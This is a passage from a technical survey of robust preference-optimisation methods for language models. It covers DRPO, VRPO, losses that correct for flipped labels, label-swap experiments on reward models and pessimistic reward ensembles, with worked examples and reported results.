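A cap of 2.5 is easy to reach with real text. The longest summaries in the experiments, at 128 tokens, reach it if each token's probability rises by just 0.7%. When Xu and colleagues tested the estimator itself, on film reviews, they used much looser caps of 100 and 40 to show the double robustness more clearly. Their direct evidence for double robustness therefore comes from settings they did not use in training.

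### Results on summaries and dialogue

Xu and colleagues trained language models with DRPO on two tasks. They used ordinary learned judges rather than reversed ones, so the experiments test DRPO against the errors such judges normally make. How and where these judges were wrong is largely unknown.

The first task was summarising Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset. The policy and the reward model were both versions of Pythia, a small public language model with a billion parameters, that the open-source project CleanRL had fine-tuned. Xu and colleagues chose this task because the reference policy was wrong. CleanRL had trained it on a filtered set of human-written summaries, but the summaries people compared came from a mixture of models.

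The experiments tested two versions of DRPO. DRPO-BT uses the same reward model as the PPO baseline and turns that model's scores into probabilities with the Bradley–Terry formula. DRPO-GPM uses the general preference model of Zhang and colleagues. The other baselines were DPO and seven of its variants, including IPO and three methods designed for noisy labels (Dr. DPO, rDPO and cDPO).

GPT-4o-mini picked the better of two summaries, shown in shuffled order. Both versions of DRPO clearly beat PPO and DPO, including at lower sampling temperatures, which make a model stick more closely to its most probable words.

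For the second task, Xu and colleagues used Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless (HH) dataset of conversations with an AI assistant. The original models were unavailable, so they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B, a public model with 1.5 billion parameters, on both preferred and rejected answers. They trained the judges from the same base model and data so that no method had extra information.

PPO was fragile on this task. When the reward model was overconfident, the policy collapsed into repeating high-reward tokens. Xu and colleagues therefore used an early checkpoint of the reward model, which agreed with 72.1% of the evaluation labels. We can't tell from that figure how much of the remaining disagreement comes from the reward model's mistakes and how much from raters disagreeing with each other.

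On new HH prompts, DRPO-GPM did best. DRPO-BT won 57% of comparisons with PPO and was about level with DPO. The comparison between DRPO-BT and PPO is the most informative about training on a wrong judge, because both methods used the same reward model to score fresh answers. DRPO-BT's advantage is consistent with the theory's prediction, but the result does not isolate the effect of the correction, because the methods also differ in their objectives and in how they estimate the KL penalty, and PPO trains an additional network to predict rewards.

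Xu and colleagues also tested the dialogue models on AlpacaEval 2.0, a broad set of general instructions. GPT-4-Turbo compared each model's answers with those of the fine-tuned model that training had started from. The conference slides by Xu, Ye and colleagues, *Doubly robust alignment for LLMs*, include a result for DPO as well as its variants. The table combines these figures with the summarisation results. The version of DRPO was DRPO-GPM on AlpacaEval and DRPO-BT on summarisation.

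| Method | DRPO's win rate against it, summaries | Its win rate over the starting model, AlpacaEval | The same, adjusted for answer length |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | shown only in a chart | 84.1% | 83.9% |
| Dr. DPO | 72.5% | 90.9% | 92.2% |
| rDPO | 65.0% | 85.7% | 86.9% |
| cDPO | 63.5% | 84.3% | 85.1% |
| CPO | 90.0% | 71.3% | 73.6% |
| ORPO | 57.5% | 53.9% | 75.9% |
| IPO | 98.5% | 78.9% | 78.3% |
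| RSO | 69.5% | 79.5% | 80.6% |
| DRPO | – | 84.8% | 86.4% |

DRPO beat every listed variant on summaries but not on AlpacaEval, where Dr. DPO was about six points ahead and rDPO slightly ahead. Xu and colleagues suggest that the HH labels are noisy and that DRPO's judge did not account for this. They expect DRPO to improve with a judge that accounts for the noise, but did not test one. DRPO's lead over plain DPO on AlpacaEval was less than one point before the length adjustment and 2.5 points after it.

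The summarisation figures also need some caution. All seven are multiples of half a point, as they would be if each came from 200 comparisons. In that case, chance alone would typically move a win rate by about 3.5 points, and the 57.5% against ORPO could be close to a tie. The 98.5% against IPO probably reflects a failed IPO run, because IPO aims at the same total preference as DRPO and did reasonably well on AlpacaEval. Xu and colleagues searched for good PPO settings but ran DPO and its variants with default or previously suggested settings.

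The AI evaluator was itself an imperfect judge. Its instructions for comparing summaries were to favour the one that dropped unnecessary detail and kept the writer's main concern, and to prefer the shorter one if it was still clear. They did not mention factual accuracy.

In one published example, a post describes a group of pupils who spent two weeks looking for a new boy at their school because they admired his name, which he took for a hazing ritual. DRPO-GPM's summary said the search lasted four weeks and described the boy as "devastated", a detail that isn't in the post. GPT-4o-mini preferred this summary for being clear and concise. The choice may still have been right, because the DPO summary was barely grammatical and said the search lasted four years. But this kind of win rate measures which model's errors the evaluator penalizes less, and people might have judged differently.

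Clipping only partly solves the noise from importance ratios, and Xu and colleagues also list as a limitation that they lacked the hardware to test much larger models. In the summarisation experiments, the reference policy was wrong by design and nobody had shown that either judge was right, so the doubly robust guarantee did not strictly cover those runs. DRPO's success there is encouraging but cannot confirm the guarantee.

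### Using a richer judge to steady a simpler one

Variance-reduced preference optimisation (VRPO), a related method, uses human labels to correct a second judge earlier, while the developer is still fitting the reward model. Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2025) present it in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning*.

VRPO uses two models of people's preferences. The primary model is the simple one that the developer intends to use in training, usually a Bradley–Terry reward model. The auxiliary model is richer. It may compare two answers directly, or it may just have more parameters. The developer fits the auxiliary model first and then fits the primary model by minimising

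The training loss is the loss on the human labels, minus the loss on the auxiliary's labels for the same pairs, plus the loss on the auxiliary's labels for new pairs from the reference policy.

All three are losses of the primary model. For the auxiliary's labels, the loss is an average over the two possible labels, weighted by the probabilities the auxiliary model gives them.

If the reference policy is correct, the recorded pairs and the new pairs follow the same distribution. The last two terms then cancel on average, whatever the auxiliary model predicts, so a reversed auxiliary model does not bias the fit. These terms can remove a particular kind of noise.

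A misspecified Bradley–Terry model cannot fit every preference, so pairs that appear too often by chance in a finite dataset skew its fit. The reference policy can generate any number of new pairs without human labels, so VRPO can replace the dataset's chance mixture of pairs with their true distribution.

In the cycle of A, B and C, where each answer beats the next with probability two thirds, the variance of the fitted rewards for a given number of labels is proportional to 0.25 with ordinary fitting, 0.22 with a perfect auxiliary model and 0.33 with a reversed one. If each answer instead beat the next with probability 0.9, the figures would be 0.25, 0.09 and 0.73. A good auxiliary model could then reduce the number of labels needed by nearly two thirds, while a reversed one would nearly triple it. These calculations assume the correct reference policy and a large dataset.

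All of these fits still converge on equal rewards. VRPO reaches the primary model's best compromise with less data but does not improve on it.

Consistent with this, Ye and colleagues prove that when the primary model is misspecified, VRPO has lower variance and mean squared error in its fitted parameters than standard methods, and the resulting policy has a smaller shortfall. The variance falls when the auxiliary model is close to people's true preferences, so the guarantee does not cover a reversed auxiliary model. If the primary model has the right form, VRPO and ordinary fitting perform equally well in large samples.

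VRPO is also doubly robust, but only when the primary model can represent the true preferences. The fit then converges on them if either the auxiliary model or the reference policy is correct. Ye and colleagues treat this double robustness as a by-product. When the primary model has the wrong form and the reference policy is also wrong, the fit is a compromise weighted by the wrong mixture of pairs, even with a perfect auxiliary model.

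For this reason, Ye and colleagues focus on cases where the developer knows the reference policy or can specify it very closely. They argue that the HH dataset meets this condition because well-trained reference policies are available. But Xu and colleagues had to train a substitute for the original HH model, which is a reason to be less confident that the dataset meets it.

One practical advantage of VRPO over DRPO is that its extra answers come from the reference policy, not the policy in training, so fitting the reward model involves no importance ratios and needs no cap. Its disadvantage is that if the developer then trains with PPO, the human labels no longer correct any error left in the reward model. VRPO can also fit methods such as DPO.

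On HH, Ye and colleagues report that evaluators favoured VRPO's answers over those of nine baselines in 53% to 98% of comparisons. The lower end is close to a tie, and the range reflects mostly differences among the baselines, so it is little evidence of how VRPO would perform with a badly wrong auxiliary model. Four of the five researchers also worked on DRPO, so the two sets of results are not independent evidence for this family of corrections.

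## Flipped labels and the losses that correct for them

DRPO and VRPO use human labels to correct a learned judge. When the labels are wrong, a correction has to rely instead on an assumption about how the errors arose.

### How flips change the recorded preference

Suppose people prefer A to B with probability p, and the dataset records the wrong winner with probability ε, whichever answer won. A label then favours A with probability

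(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p).

The first part covers people who chose A and whose labels are correct, and the second covers people who chose B and whose labels were flipped. The table uses the pair with p = 0.8. Its last column shows the result of DPO with unlimited labels, β = 0.5, and a reference policy that gives each answer half the time.

| Flip rate ε | Share of labels favouring A | Probability of A after DPO |
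|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| 0.2 | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| 0.4 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.06 |

The formula can also be written as ½ + (1 − 2ε)(p − ½), so flips multiply the preference's distance from one half by 1 − 2ε. When the flip rate is below one half, most labels still favour the better answer, and DPO improves on the reference policy, but by less. At one half the labels carry no information, and above it DPO learns the opposite preference.

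A developer could lower β to make up for the weaker signal on a single pair, but no single value of β works for all pairs, because flips weaken lopsided preferences the most. At a flip rate of 0.2, the log-odds fall by 46% for the 80/20 pair and by 71% for a pair that splits 99 to 1.

With limited data, the flip rate that training can tolerate depends on the dataset. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) analyses a simplified setting in which prompts fall into two clusters with opposite preferred responses. Its results cover DPO, IPO and related losses after a limited number of training steps. If the clusters are far enough apart, the trained model orders almost all new pairs correctly as long as the flip rate is below one half by at least a margin proportional to √(log N/N), where N is the number of examples. Increasing N from 100 to 10,000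 makes this margin about seven times smaller. At a flip rate of exactly one half, the expected error rate is one half regardless of the amount of data.

### Smoothing the labels or removing the bias

Two early corrections to DPO take ε as an input. Let L₊ be the ordinary DPO loss for a record, −log σ(β·h), and let L₋ be the loss with the label swapped, −log σ(−β·h).

Conservative DPO (cDPO), from a 2023 note by Eric Mitchell, uses a weighted average of the two:

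(1 − ε)L₊ + εL₋.

This is label smoothing, a standard technique in which each label counts as mostly, but not entirely, certain. Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, proposed a different loss, robust DPO (rDPO):

[(1 − ε)L₊ − εL₋] / (1 − 2ε).

Averaged over the random flips, the rDPO loss equals the DPO loss on the correct labels. For example, if β·h is 1 for the answer the person really chose, the DPO loss on the correct label is 0.31. With a flip probability ε of 0.2, the rDPO loss is −0.02 when the recorded label is correct and 1.65 when it is flipped. The average, 0.8 · (−0.02) + 0.2 · 1.65, is again 0.31.

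If q is the share of labels favouring A, then with unlimited labels the model's fitted preference for A is

- q under DPO,
- (1 − ε)q + ε(1 − q) under cDPO,
- (q − ε)/(1 − 2ε) under rDPO.

With a true preference of 0.8 and a flip rate of 0.2, the observed preference q is 0.68. DPO learns 0.68, while rDPO corrects for the flips and recovers 0.48/0.6 = 0.8. cDPO shrinks the already reduced preference further toward 0.5 and learns 0.61.

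cDPO is useful for a different problem. Most datasets have one label per pair, and a flexible model can keep lowering the DPO loss by becoming ever more certain of each label, including the flipped ones. The cDPO loss for a single label is smallest when the model gives that label a probability of 1 − ε, which limits overconfidence. The rDPO loss has the opposite weakness. For a single label, it falls without limit as the model grows more certain, so rDPO depends on many labels constraining the same parameters.

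Removing the bias also magnifies chance errors. Even when the flip rate is known, estimating the preference of 0.8 to a given precision takes 3.8 times as many labels at a flip rate of 0.2 as with no flips, and about 39 times as many at 0.4. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues prove a similar result for a simple class of policies. Their bound on the shortfall in reward is proportional to 1/(1 − 2ε), where ε is the flip rate, so keeping the bound constant takes 2.8 times as many labels at 0.2 and 25 times as many at 0.4.

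### What the labels cannot reveal

Suppose the true flip rate is 0.8 but the developer believes it is 0.2. Labels then favour A 32% of the time, and rDPO estimates the preference for A as (0.32 − 0.2)/0.6 = 0.2. This estimate implies that people prefer B by four to one, and its standard error is the same as when rDPO correctly recovered 0.8.

Labels alone cannot reveal the mistake. A preference of 0.8 with a flip rate of 0.8 produces the same distribution of labels as a preference of 0.2 with a flip rate of 0.2. In general, replacing p with 1 − p and ε with 1 − ε leaves the formula unchanged, so mostly flipped labels look the same as mostly correct labels from a population with the opposite preferences.

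The formula still works when the flip rate ε is above one half. With ε set to 0.8, rDPO returns (0.32 − 0.8)/(−0.6) = 0.8, the right answer. The labels alone can't show whether most of them are flipped, so Ray Chowdhury and colleagues assume they aren't and restrict ε to values below one half. Their theory treats the flip rate as known, but in practice they choose it by cross-validation, comparing settings on held-out data. If the held-out labels have the same flips, cross-validation can't reveal that most labels are flipped, though a small set of labels from a trusted source could.

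Even when the flip rate ε is below one half, the labels on one pair don't determine it. If 68% of the labels favor one response, that is consistent with no flips and a true preference of 0.68, with 10% flips and a true preference of 0.725, or with 32% flips and unanimous agreement. Many labels on many pairs would narrow the range, because the share favoring either response in a pair can't exceed 1 − ε.

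Estimates of flip rates in real datasets therefore need care. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) infers a noise rate of 10–15% from the roughly 63% agreement between researchers and annotators on HH. But divided opinion alone could explain that figure. Two people who each independently prefer A with probability 0.755 agree 63% of the time, even if neither makes a mistake.

### One loss with three ways to set the flip rate

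Three newer methods share a loss, although their papers present it in different forms. If p̂ is the model's probability for the recorded preference, σ(β·h), the loss is

−log[(1 − ε)p̂ + ε(1 − p̂)].

This loss is the negative log-likelihood of the recorded label, allowing for flips. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues considered it but chose rDPO because this loss, averaged over the flips, does not equal the DPO loss on correct labels. With unlimited labels and the right ε, however, its minimum is at the true preference probability, so it also recovers 0.8 from 0.68.

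The losses differ in how strongly a single record moves the model. The table gives the weight each loss puts on a record's gradient when ε is 0.2. A positive weight raises the recorded winner's probability relative to the loser's, and a negative weight lowers it.

| Model's probability for the recorded label | DPO | cDPO | rDPO | Likelihood with flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.95 | 0.75 | 1.28 | 0.12 |
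| 50% | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.83 | 0.30 |
| 95% | 0.05 | −0.15 | 0.38 | 0.04 |

rDPO adds the same amount, ε/(1 − 2ε), to every record's weight, and relies on correct labels outnumbering flipped ones. The likelihood loss nearly ignores a label that the model confidently contradicts. This helps when the label is wrong, but it also makes the model slow to correct a confident mistake of its own.

**A single rate for the whole dataset.** Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, call their version unbiased DPO (UDPO) and write it as

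−log[(exp(β·h) + a)/(exp(β·h) + 1)], with a = ε/(1 − ε).

This equals the likelihood loss plus a constant, so it has the same gradient. They also apply it to reward models. The developer doesn't need to know ε, because Wang and colleagues treat *a* as a tunable parameter and prove that setting it too high does no harm.

That proof assumes that people's true preference for the better answer is always 1. When people disagree, the claim holds only for the order of the answers. If p is 0.8 and the labels are clean, but the developer assumes a flip rate of 0.2, the loss keeps falling until the model gives A a probability of 1. The policy then always answers A, whatever β is, so the developer can't control how far training moves it on that pair.

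In the main experiment, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on HH and TL;DR, with 0%, 20% or 40% of the labels flipped in addition to any existing errors. GPT-5 compared each trained model's answers with those of the model before preference training. The methods they tested included Dr. DPO, which hedges against the worst case among datasets similar to the observed one rather than correcting for a particular flip rate. The table gives the win rates in per cent.

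| Method | HH, 0% | HH, 20% | HH, 40% | TL;DR, 0% | TL;DR, 20% | TL;DR, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 85.4 | 80.4 | 69.8 | 72.2 | 64.6 | 56.1 |
| cDPO | 85.3 | 80.2 | 70.9 | 69.6 | 61.0 | 57.0 |
| rDPO | 88.0 | 89.3 | 84.4 | 85.9 | 83.5 | 77.3 |
| Dr. DPO | 88.2 | 88.2 | 81.6 | 86.8 | 84.3 | 82.9 |
| UDPO | 90.8 | 90.4 | 85.6 | 86.3 | 85.3 | 77.2 |

UDPO beat DPO by a wide margin but Dr. DPO by less than one point on average, and Dr. DPO was clearly better on TL;DR with 40% flips. cDPO was no better than DPO on average, as its double shrinkage would suggest. When a reward model built on Qwen-3-1.7B was trained on HH with 40% flips and no correction, the answers it ranked best out of 20 beat the original model's default answers only 43.9% of the time. With the corrected loss, the figure was 58.2%.

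UDPO fails if most labels are flipped, because *a* must stay below 1. Wang and colleagues extend the method to flip rates that vary between examples, but the same limit applies to every example. The guarantee therefore fails if even a small group of pairs has mostly flipped labels.

*When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025; not the DRPO team) estimates a separate flip rate for each pair. Its method, flipping-aware DPO (FA-DPO), predicts the rate with a logistic regression on the answers' lengths, their probabilities under the language model, and the rewards implied by the policy. Training alternates between the regression and the policy. When the estimated rate for a pair exceeds one half, the gradient reverses and the policy learns the opposite of the recorded label.

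To test FA-DPO, the researchers built an artificial flipping rule from these features and flipped the label of every pair whose score under the rule passed a threshold. FA-DPO could use only the length features, so it did not have the full rule. The researchers trained Pythia with 40% of labels flipped on HH_Golden, a dataset with a wide gap in quality between preferred and rejected answers. DPO ordered 58.6% of clean test pairs correctly, and FA-DPO ordered 98.8% correctly. Against the model before preference training, DPO had a win rate of 26.9% and FA-DPO had a win rate of 78.6%.

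On UltraFeedback, flipped labels reduced DPO's accuracy on preference pairs from 68.2% to 51.9%, but its win rate only from 67.0% to 64.4%. Accuracy can therefore fall a lot without the model's answers getting much worse. At the same flip rate, FA-DPO reached 70.8% accuracy and a 69.8% win rate.

The test favours FA-DPO because the flips followed a logistic rule on features that partly overlap with the ones FA-DPO uses. Methods that assume a single flip rate for all pairs could not match a pattern in which some pairs were always flipped and others never were. FA-DPO could fail in the same way if real flips depended on something outside its features, such as the topic.

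*When Human Preferences Flip* proves that the policy converges on the true preferences if the flip rates are accurate, and that the flip rates converge if the policy's preferences are accurate, but neither result covers the case where both start out wrong. A mirror-image solution is also possible, because changing the sign of the regression's coefficients turns every flip rate ε into 1 − ε. The result therefore depends on the starting point. In one comparison with 20% of labels flipped, training the flip model before alternating between it and the policy raised accuracy from 77.0% to 98.4% and the win rate from 53.2% to 82.9%.

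*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) gives each record its own reliability weight w, which replaces 1 − ε in the loss. A weight of 1 gives ordinary DPO, ½ gives the record no influence, and 0 reverses the label in training.

RW-DPO gives every record its own weight. Unrestricted weights would let the model fit any dataset, so the method adds a penalty for lowering them. The penalty stops growing beyond a certain point, so the algorithm can still reverse a label completely. Training starts with ordinary DPO. The algorithm then keeps a record's weight at 1 if the model's preference matches the label or conflicts with it only mildly, and lowers the weight if the conflict is strong. The policy then trains on the weighted records, and the cycle repeats.

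Luo and colleagues also prove a limit on how well any such method can identify flipped labels. If a record is equally likely to be correct or flipped, even someone who knows that people prefer A with probability 0.8 will misclassify it 20% of the time, because an honest minority choice looks the same as a flip. A method can be guaranteed to identify every flip among 20,000 single-label comparisons only if fewer than about one person in 20,000 disagrees with the majority preference.

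In simulations where only near-unanimous preferences were flipped, RW-DPO flagged 95% of the flips and 0.8% of the correct labels. It was much less precise with a language model. Luo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on 19,852 UltraFeedback comparisons with randomly flipped labels. The table gives each method's percentage win rate against DPO trained without added flips. PLC-DPO, another 2026 method, estimates whether each label is correct, flipped or a tie and blends the corresponding losses. cDPO and rDPO received the true flip rate.

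| Method | No added flips | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0 | 45.9 | 41.7 | 34.5 |
| cDPO | – | 43.9 | 36.6 | 29.9 |
| rDPO | – | 49.4 | 46.6 | 40.0 |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8 | 53.7 | 54.2 | 54.0 |
| RW-DPO | 52.8 | 53.4 | 53.7 | 55.1 |

RW-DPO's win rate did not fall as flips increased, but this may not be because it found the flips. It flagged only about 30% of the flipped labels, along with 11–13% of the correct ones. PLC-DPO spread its corrections evenly across flipped and correct pairs and did just as well. Both methods also beat DPO without added flips. They may be correcting errors already in UltraFeedback or keeping the model from overfitting difficult labels. The evaluator was also a learned judge, the original version of the Llama-based reward model that Puri and Prakash retrained.

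RW-DPO depends on the initial DPO model having roughly the right preferences. Randomly flipping fewer than half the labels should usually not reverse those preferences. But Luo and colleagues describe how flips tied to particular features can lead DPO to the wrong preferences even when they are a minority, and RW-DPO then stays close to those wrong preferences. When most labels are flipped, the penalty favours keeping the wrong labels, because trusting them requires fewer reversals than correcting them. The paper's recovery guarantees also don't cover the settings used for the language model.

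### Swapping labels on purpose

Wu measured what happens to a reward model when nobody corrects for flipped labels. The paper begins with a study of how easily people overlook them. Fifty participants repeatedly chose between two AI answers and then explained some of their choices. In 200 cases, the page presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen. They objected in only 9% of these cases. This suggests that annotators reviewing their own labels would miss many recording errors, but it doesn't show how often such errors occur.

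For the main experiment, Wu trained Bradley–Terry reward models on the 160,800 training pairs in HH, swapping 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the labels at random. One set of models used DeBERTa-v3-base, with 86 million parameters, and the other used Gemma-2-2B, with two billion. Wu left the test labels unchanged.

The study's main measure was the average reward margin, which is how far the preferred answer's score exceeds the other's. Wu estimates from a curve fitted to the results that the margin halves at a swap rate of 16.3% for DeBERTa and 32.6% for Gemma. Accuracy changed much less. For DeBERTa, it fell by 0.9 points at 10% swaps, 2.5 at 20% and 4.5 at 30%. It reached chance only at 50%, where it had fallen by 17.4 points.

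The flip formula explains most of this difference. At swap rates below one half, random swaps weaken the preference without changing which answer most labels favour, so accuracy falls only because the model has less signal to learn from. The margin, however, shrinks even with unlimited data. For the 80/20 pair, an exactly fitted reward model would lose half its margin at a swap rate of 22%, and for any preferences the rate that halves the margin is at most 25%. Gemma's 32.6% is above that limit, so it must partly reflect how the model was trained and how the curve was fitted. Two architectures are also too few to show that larger models are generally more robust.

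Accuracy also hides changes that cancel out. With 10% of labels swapped, the DeBERTa model ordered 11% of test pairs differently from the clean model. Its accuracy was 0.9 points lower, so about 6% of pairs went from right to wrong and 5% from wrong to right. Some of these changes would probably also occur between two clean training runs. With 50% swapped, the labels carried no information, but the scores still had a rank correlation of 0.39 with answer length, which a developer could mistake for a learned preference.

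The effect of wrong labels depends on which pairs they fall in as well as how many there are. Wu also swapped all the labels in the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins (the close pairs) and, separately, in the 30% with the largest (the clear pairs). Swapping the close pairs nearly destroyed the signal in both architectures, while swapping the clear pairs left it largely intact. In DeBERTa, the close swaps changed the order of 40% of test pairs, compared with 23% for the clear swaps and 20% for random swaps at the same rate. These targeted swaps violate the assumption behind cDPO, rDPO and UDPO, because the flip rate is 100% in one group of pairs and zero elsewhere.

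To see the effect on a language model's answers, Wu generated 64 responses to each of 200 prompts and scored them with each DeBERTa or Gemma reward model. Wu then used best-of-N selection, a simple alternative to training that picks the highest-scoring response.

Wu scored the selected answers with the clean reward model. Using that same model to select the best of many answers raised the average score by 0.335. The gain shrank as the share of swapped labels increased and disappeared at 50%, where selection was no better than picking an answer at random. Each corrupted model's own scores for the selected answers still rose with the number of answers available. These results measure agreement with the clean reward model, not with people, and Wu did not train a policy on the corrupted rewards.

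## Ensembles, pessimism and the search for a judge's errors

Corrections for flipped labels need a flip rate or a rule for estimating one. Methods that use several judges, or a range of rewards around one judge, can be used without knowing how the judge goes wrong. They are more conservative where the possible rewards differ.

### Matching a policy to a reward model

*Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) starts from DPO's overconfidence when each preference pair has only one label. DPO's loss is lowest when the losing answer has zero probability, even if the winning answer's probability is only slightly above zero. A policy can therefore minimise the loss while giving almost all its probability to answers that never appeared in the dataset.

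Their remedy, reward-model distillation, brings back an explicit judge. The developer fits a reward model r and then trains the policy to minimise

[r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) − β·h]²,

where h is the log importance ratio of y₁ minus that of y₂. This loss matches DPO's implicit reward, β times the log importance ratio, to the explicit one. If the reward model scores y₁ two points higher, the loss is smallest at β·h = 2 and rises on both sides, so nothing drives a probability to zero. The pairs need no labels at this stage, and the reward model can score them all in advance.

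Fisch and colleagues prove that distillation reaches the exact solution of the penalised objective if the pairs cover every possible answer. Distillation therefore carries over all of the judge's errors, and with a reversed judge it produces the same policy as PPO-based training.

### Optimising against a family of reward models

To guard against a bad judge, Fisch and colleagues replace the single reward model with a family S of plausible ones. The ideal policy π maximises

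min over r in S of (E_π[r] − E_ref[r]) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The bracket is the policy's gain over the reference policy under one reward model, and the minimum selects the model with the smallest gain. Reinforcement learning researchers call this approach pessimism.

The reference policy has zero gain and incurs no penalty, so the best policy must score at least zero. The best policy's gain is therefore at least β times its KL divergence under every reward in the family. If the true reward is in the family, the trained policy cannot be worse than the reference, even if the developer does not know which reward is right.

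A pessimistic ensemble depends on at least one member being a reasonable proxy for the true reward. A small family may not contain one. In a very large family, some member will score any given change poorly, so the policy will hardly move. Fisch and colleagues recommend the smallest family that includes a reasonable approximation, which is sensible but hard to do without knowing the true reward.

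The loss used in practice is also less protective than the objective. It computes the distillation loss for each member, keeps only the smallest, and adds a small penalty for leaving the reference policy. Suppose the family contains the true reward, which scores A 1.39 above B, and a weaker reversed judge, which scores B 0.5 above A. Moving towards either response lowers the expected reward under one of the two, so the objective is highest at the unchanged reference policy. But at that policy the squared mismatch is 1.92 for the true reward and only 0.25 for the reversed judge, so training fits the reversed judge and lowers A's probability from 50% to about 38%.

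The gap comes from a theorem that Fisch and colleagues use to derive the loss. Its proof swaps a maximum and a minimum, which is valid if the family contains every weighted average of its members, but a list of separate reward models does not contain those averages. The example follows from the formulas, and they did not observe it in training.

### Results with skewed preference data

For their main test, Fisch and colleagues relabelled the TL;DR summarisation data with a reward model that served as an oracle, so that they would know the right answers. They then selected training sets of 30,000 pairs, varying the share in which the longer summary won from 20% to 80%. This skewed the mix of pairs, but every label still agreed with the oracle. The ensemble version used five reward models, trained on subsets where that share was 20%, 40%, 50%, 60% and 80%.

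The oracle tended to score longer summaries higher, so the hard cases were the sets in which longer summaries won half the time or less. On those sets, distillation from either a single reward model or the ensemble got higher oracle scores than DPO and IPO, and the ensemble generally did best. When longer summaries won more than 60% of the time, distillation from a single reward model did best.

The ensemble seems to have worked for the intended reason. When the policy's training pairs favoured short summaries, the reward model that best matched the policy was often one trained on pairs that favoured long summaries. But the researchers could build in this variety because they knew length was the problem. When they made an ensemble from different stages of one reward model's training, they saw no gain.

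Without a deliberate skew, the benefit was small. On Anthropic's Helpfulness data, the ensemble method won 65.8% of comparisons with the starting model, while DPO won 64.2%. Head to head, the ensemble method won 49.7% and DPO 46.9%, with the rest tied.

### A penalty for answers with little data

A developer with only one reward estimate can still be pessimistic. Ahmed, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization for Offline Learning*, give each answer an uncertainty radius κ and assume that its true reward lies within κ of the estimate r̂. They call the method Robust DPO, but it is unrelated to the rDPO loss for flipped labels. In the worst case, every reward is at the bottom of its interval, so the best policy is proportional to

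π_ref(y|x) · exp((r̂(x, y) − κ(x, y))/β).

This is the ordinary DPO solution multiplied by exp(−κ/β) and rescaled, so a developer can apply the correction to a finished model.

The radius depends on how well comparisons connect an answer to the others. Suppose the dataset compares A with B 100 times, A with C four times, and B with C never. Under the formula, C's penalty is nearly twice that of A or B. If A and B were the only answers, their penalties would be equal and cancel, leaving the DPO policy unchanged.

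Pessimism of this kind would help in Gans's example because the overrated answer there is also rare. This third answer was poor but had the highest reward, only 0.02 above that of the best answer. If its penalty exceeded the best answer's by more than 0.02, the policy would no longer collapse onto it as β fell.

Pessimism does not guard against a systematic error on common answers. Ahmed and colleagues prove that the confidence intervals contain the true reward with high probability, but they assume that the labels follow that reward. If a reversed judge wrote the labels, more data would shrink the intervals around the wrong values.

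The measured gains are modest. Ahmed and colleagues tested their method in a gridworld, a simulated task in which an agent moves between squares, where they made some actions risky and some comparisons rare. The method earned an average return of 0.609, compared with 0.570 for DPO, and broke the task's constraints 73% less often. They also tested a simpler penalty, based on the model's own margin between two answers, on a Qwen model of half a billion parameters with the HH data. Accuracy stayed at 58%, while the average gap in log probability between preferred and rejected answers rose from 21.97 to 23.05. The confidence interval for accuracy ran from 48% to 67%, a width consistent with about 100 test pairs, so the test could easily have missed a real change in either direction.

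### Training two policies to find reversed comparisons

In *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026) search for the uncertain answers that pessimism avoids, so that people can label the comparisons a judge is most likely to get wrong.

Their target is a comparison on which the judges, taken together, reverse a clear preference. Let ḡ be the average probability that an ensemble of preference models gives to y over y′. The comparison is ε-adversarial if

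(g* − ½)(ḡ − ½) < 0 and |g* − ½| > ε.

The first condition requires that people favor one option and the ensemble favors the other. The second excludes near-ties, where a reversal matters little. For A and B, where g* is 0.8, an ensemble average of 0.2 meets the definition for any ε below 0.3.

Nobody can check this definition during training, because g* is unknown for newly written answers. Formenti and colleagues use the variance of the ensemble's predictions instead. They train two language models in a Stackelberg game, in which one player moves first and the other responds. The Leader answers a prompt and is trained to keep the variance low. The Follower sees the prompt and the Leader's answer, and is trained to write an alternative that makes the variance as high as possible. KL penalties keep both near their starting models.

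The Leader is trained too, because a Follower trained against a fixed Leader might learn tricks that work only against that Leader. In a separate test of instruction-following, a Follower trained against a learning Leader satisfied every checkable instruction in 35% of prompts, compared with 28% for one trained against a fixed Leader.

The ensemble had five preference models of the type that Zhang and colleagues proposed. All were built on the same 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, but each was trained on a separate set of about 10,000 comparisons. A larger language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, supplied every label in place of people, so all the errors below are disagreements with that model.

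Formenti and colleagues first checked whether variance predicts error, using 37,614 comparisons from new prompts. The ensemble disagreed with the oracle on 24.3% of all comparisons, but on only 8.0% in the tenth with the lowest variance and 40.6% in the tenth with the highest. A randomly chosen error had higher variance than a randomly chosen correct prediction 67% of the time. So variance helps predict errors, but the highest tenth contains only about a sixth of them.

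They then compared the trained pair of policies with the untrained pair on held-out prompts. A comparison counts as a candidate if its variance is high enough to rank in the top 10% for the untrained pair.

| Result on held-out prompts | Untrained pair | Trained pair |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons that are candidates | 10.0% | 33.7% |
| Candidates that also reverse the oracle's preference | 4.4% | 9.6% |
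| The same, counting only clear preferences (ε = 0.3) | 2.6% | 7.0% |
| All comparisons that reverse the oracle's preference | 34.3% | 19.4% |

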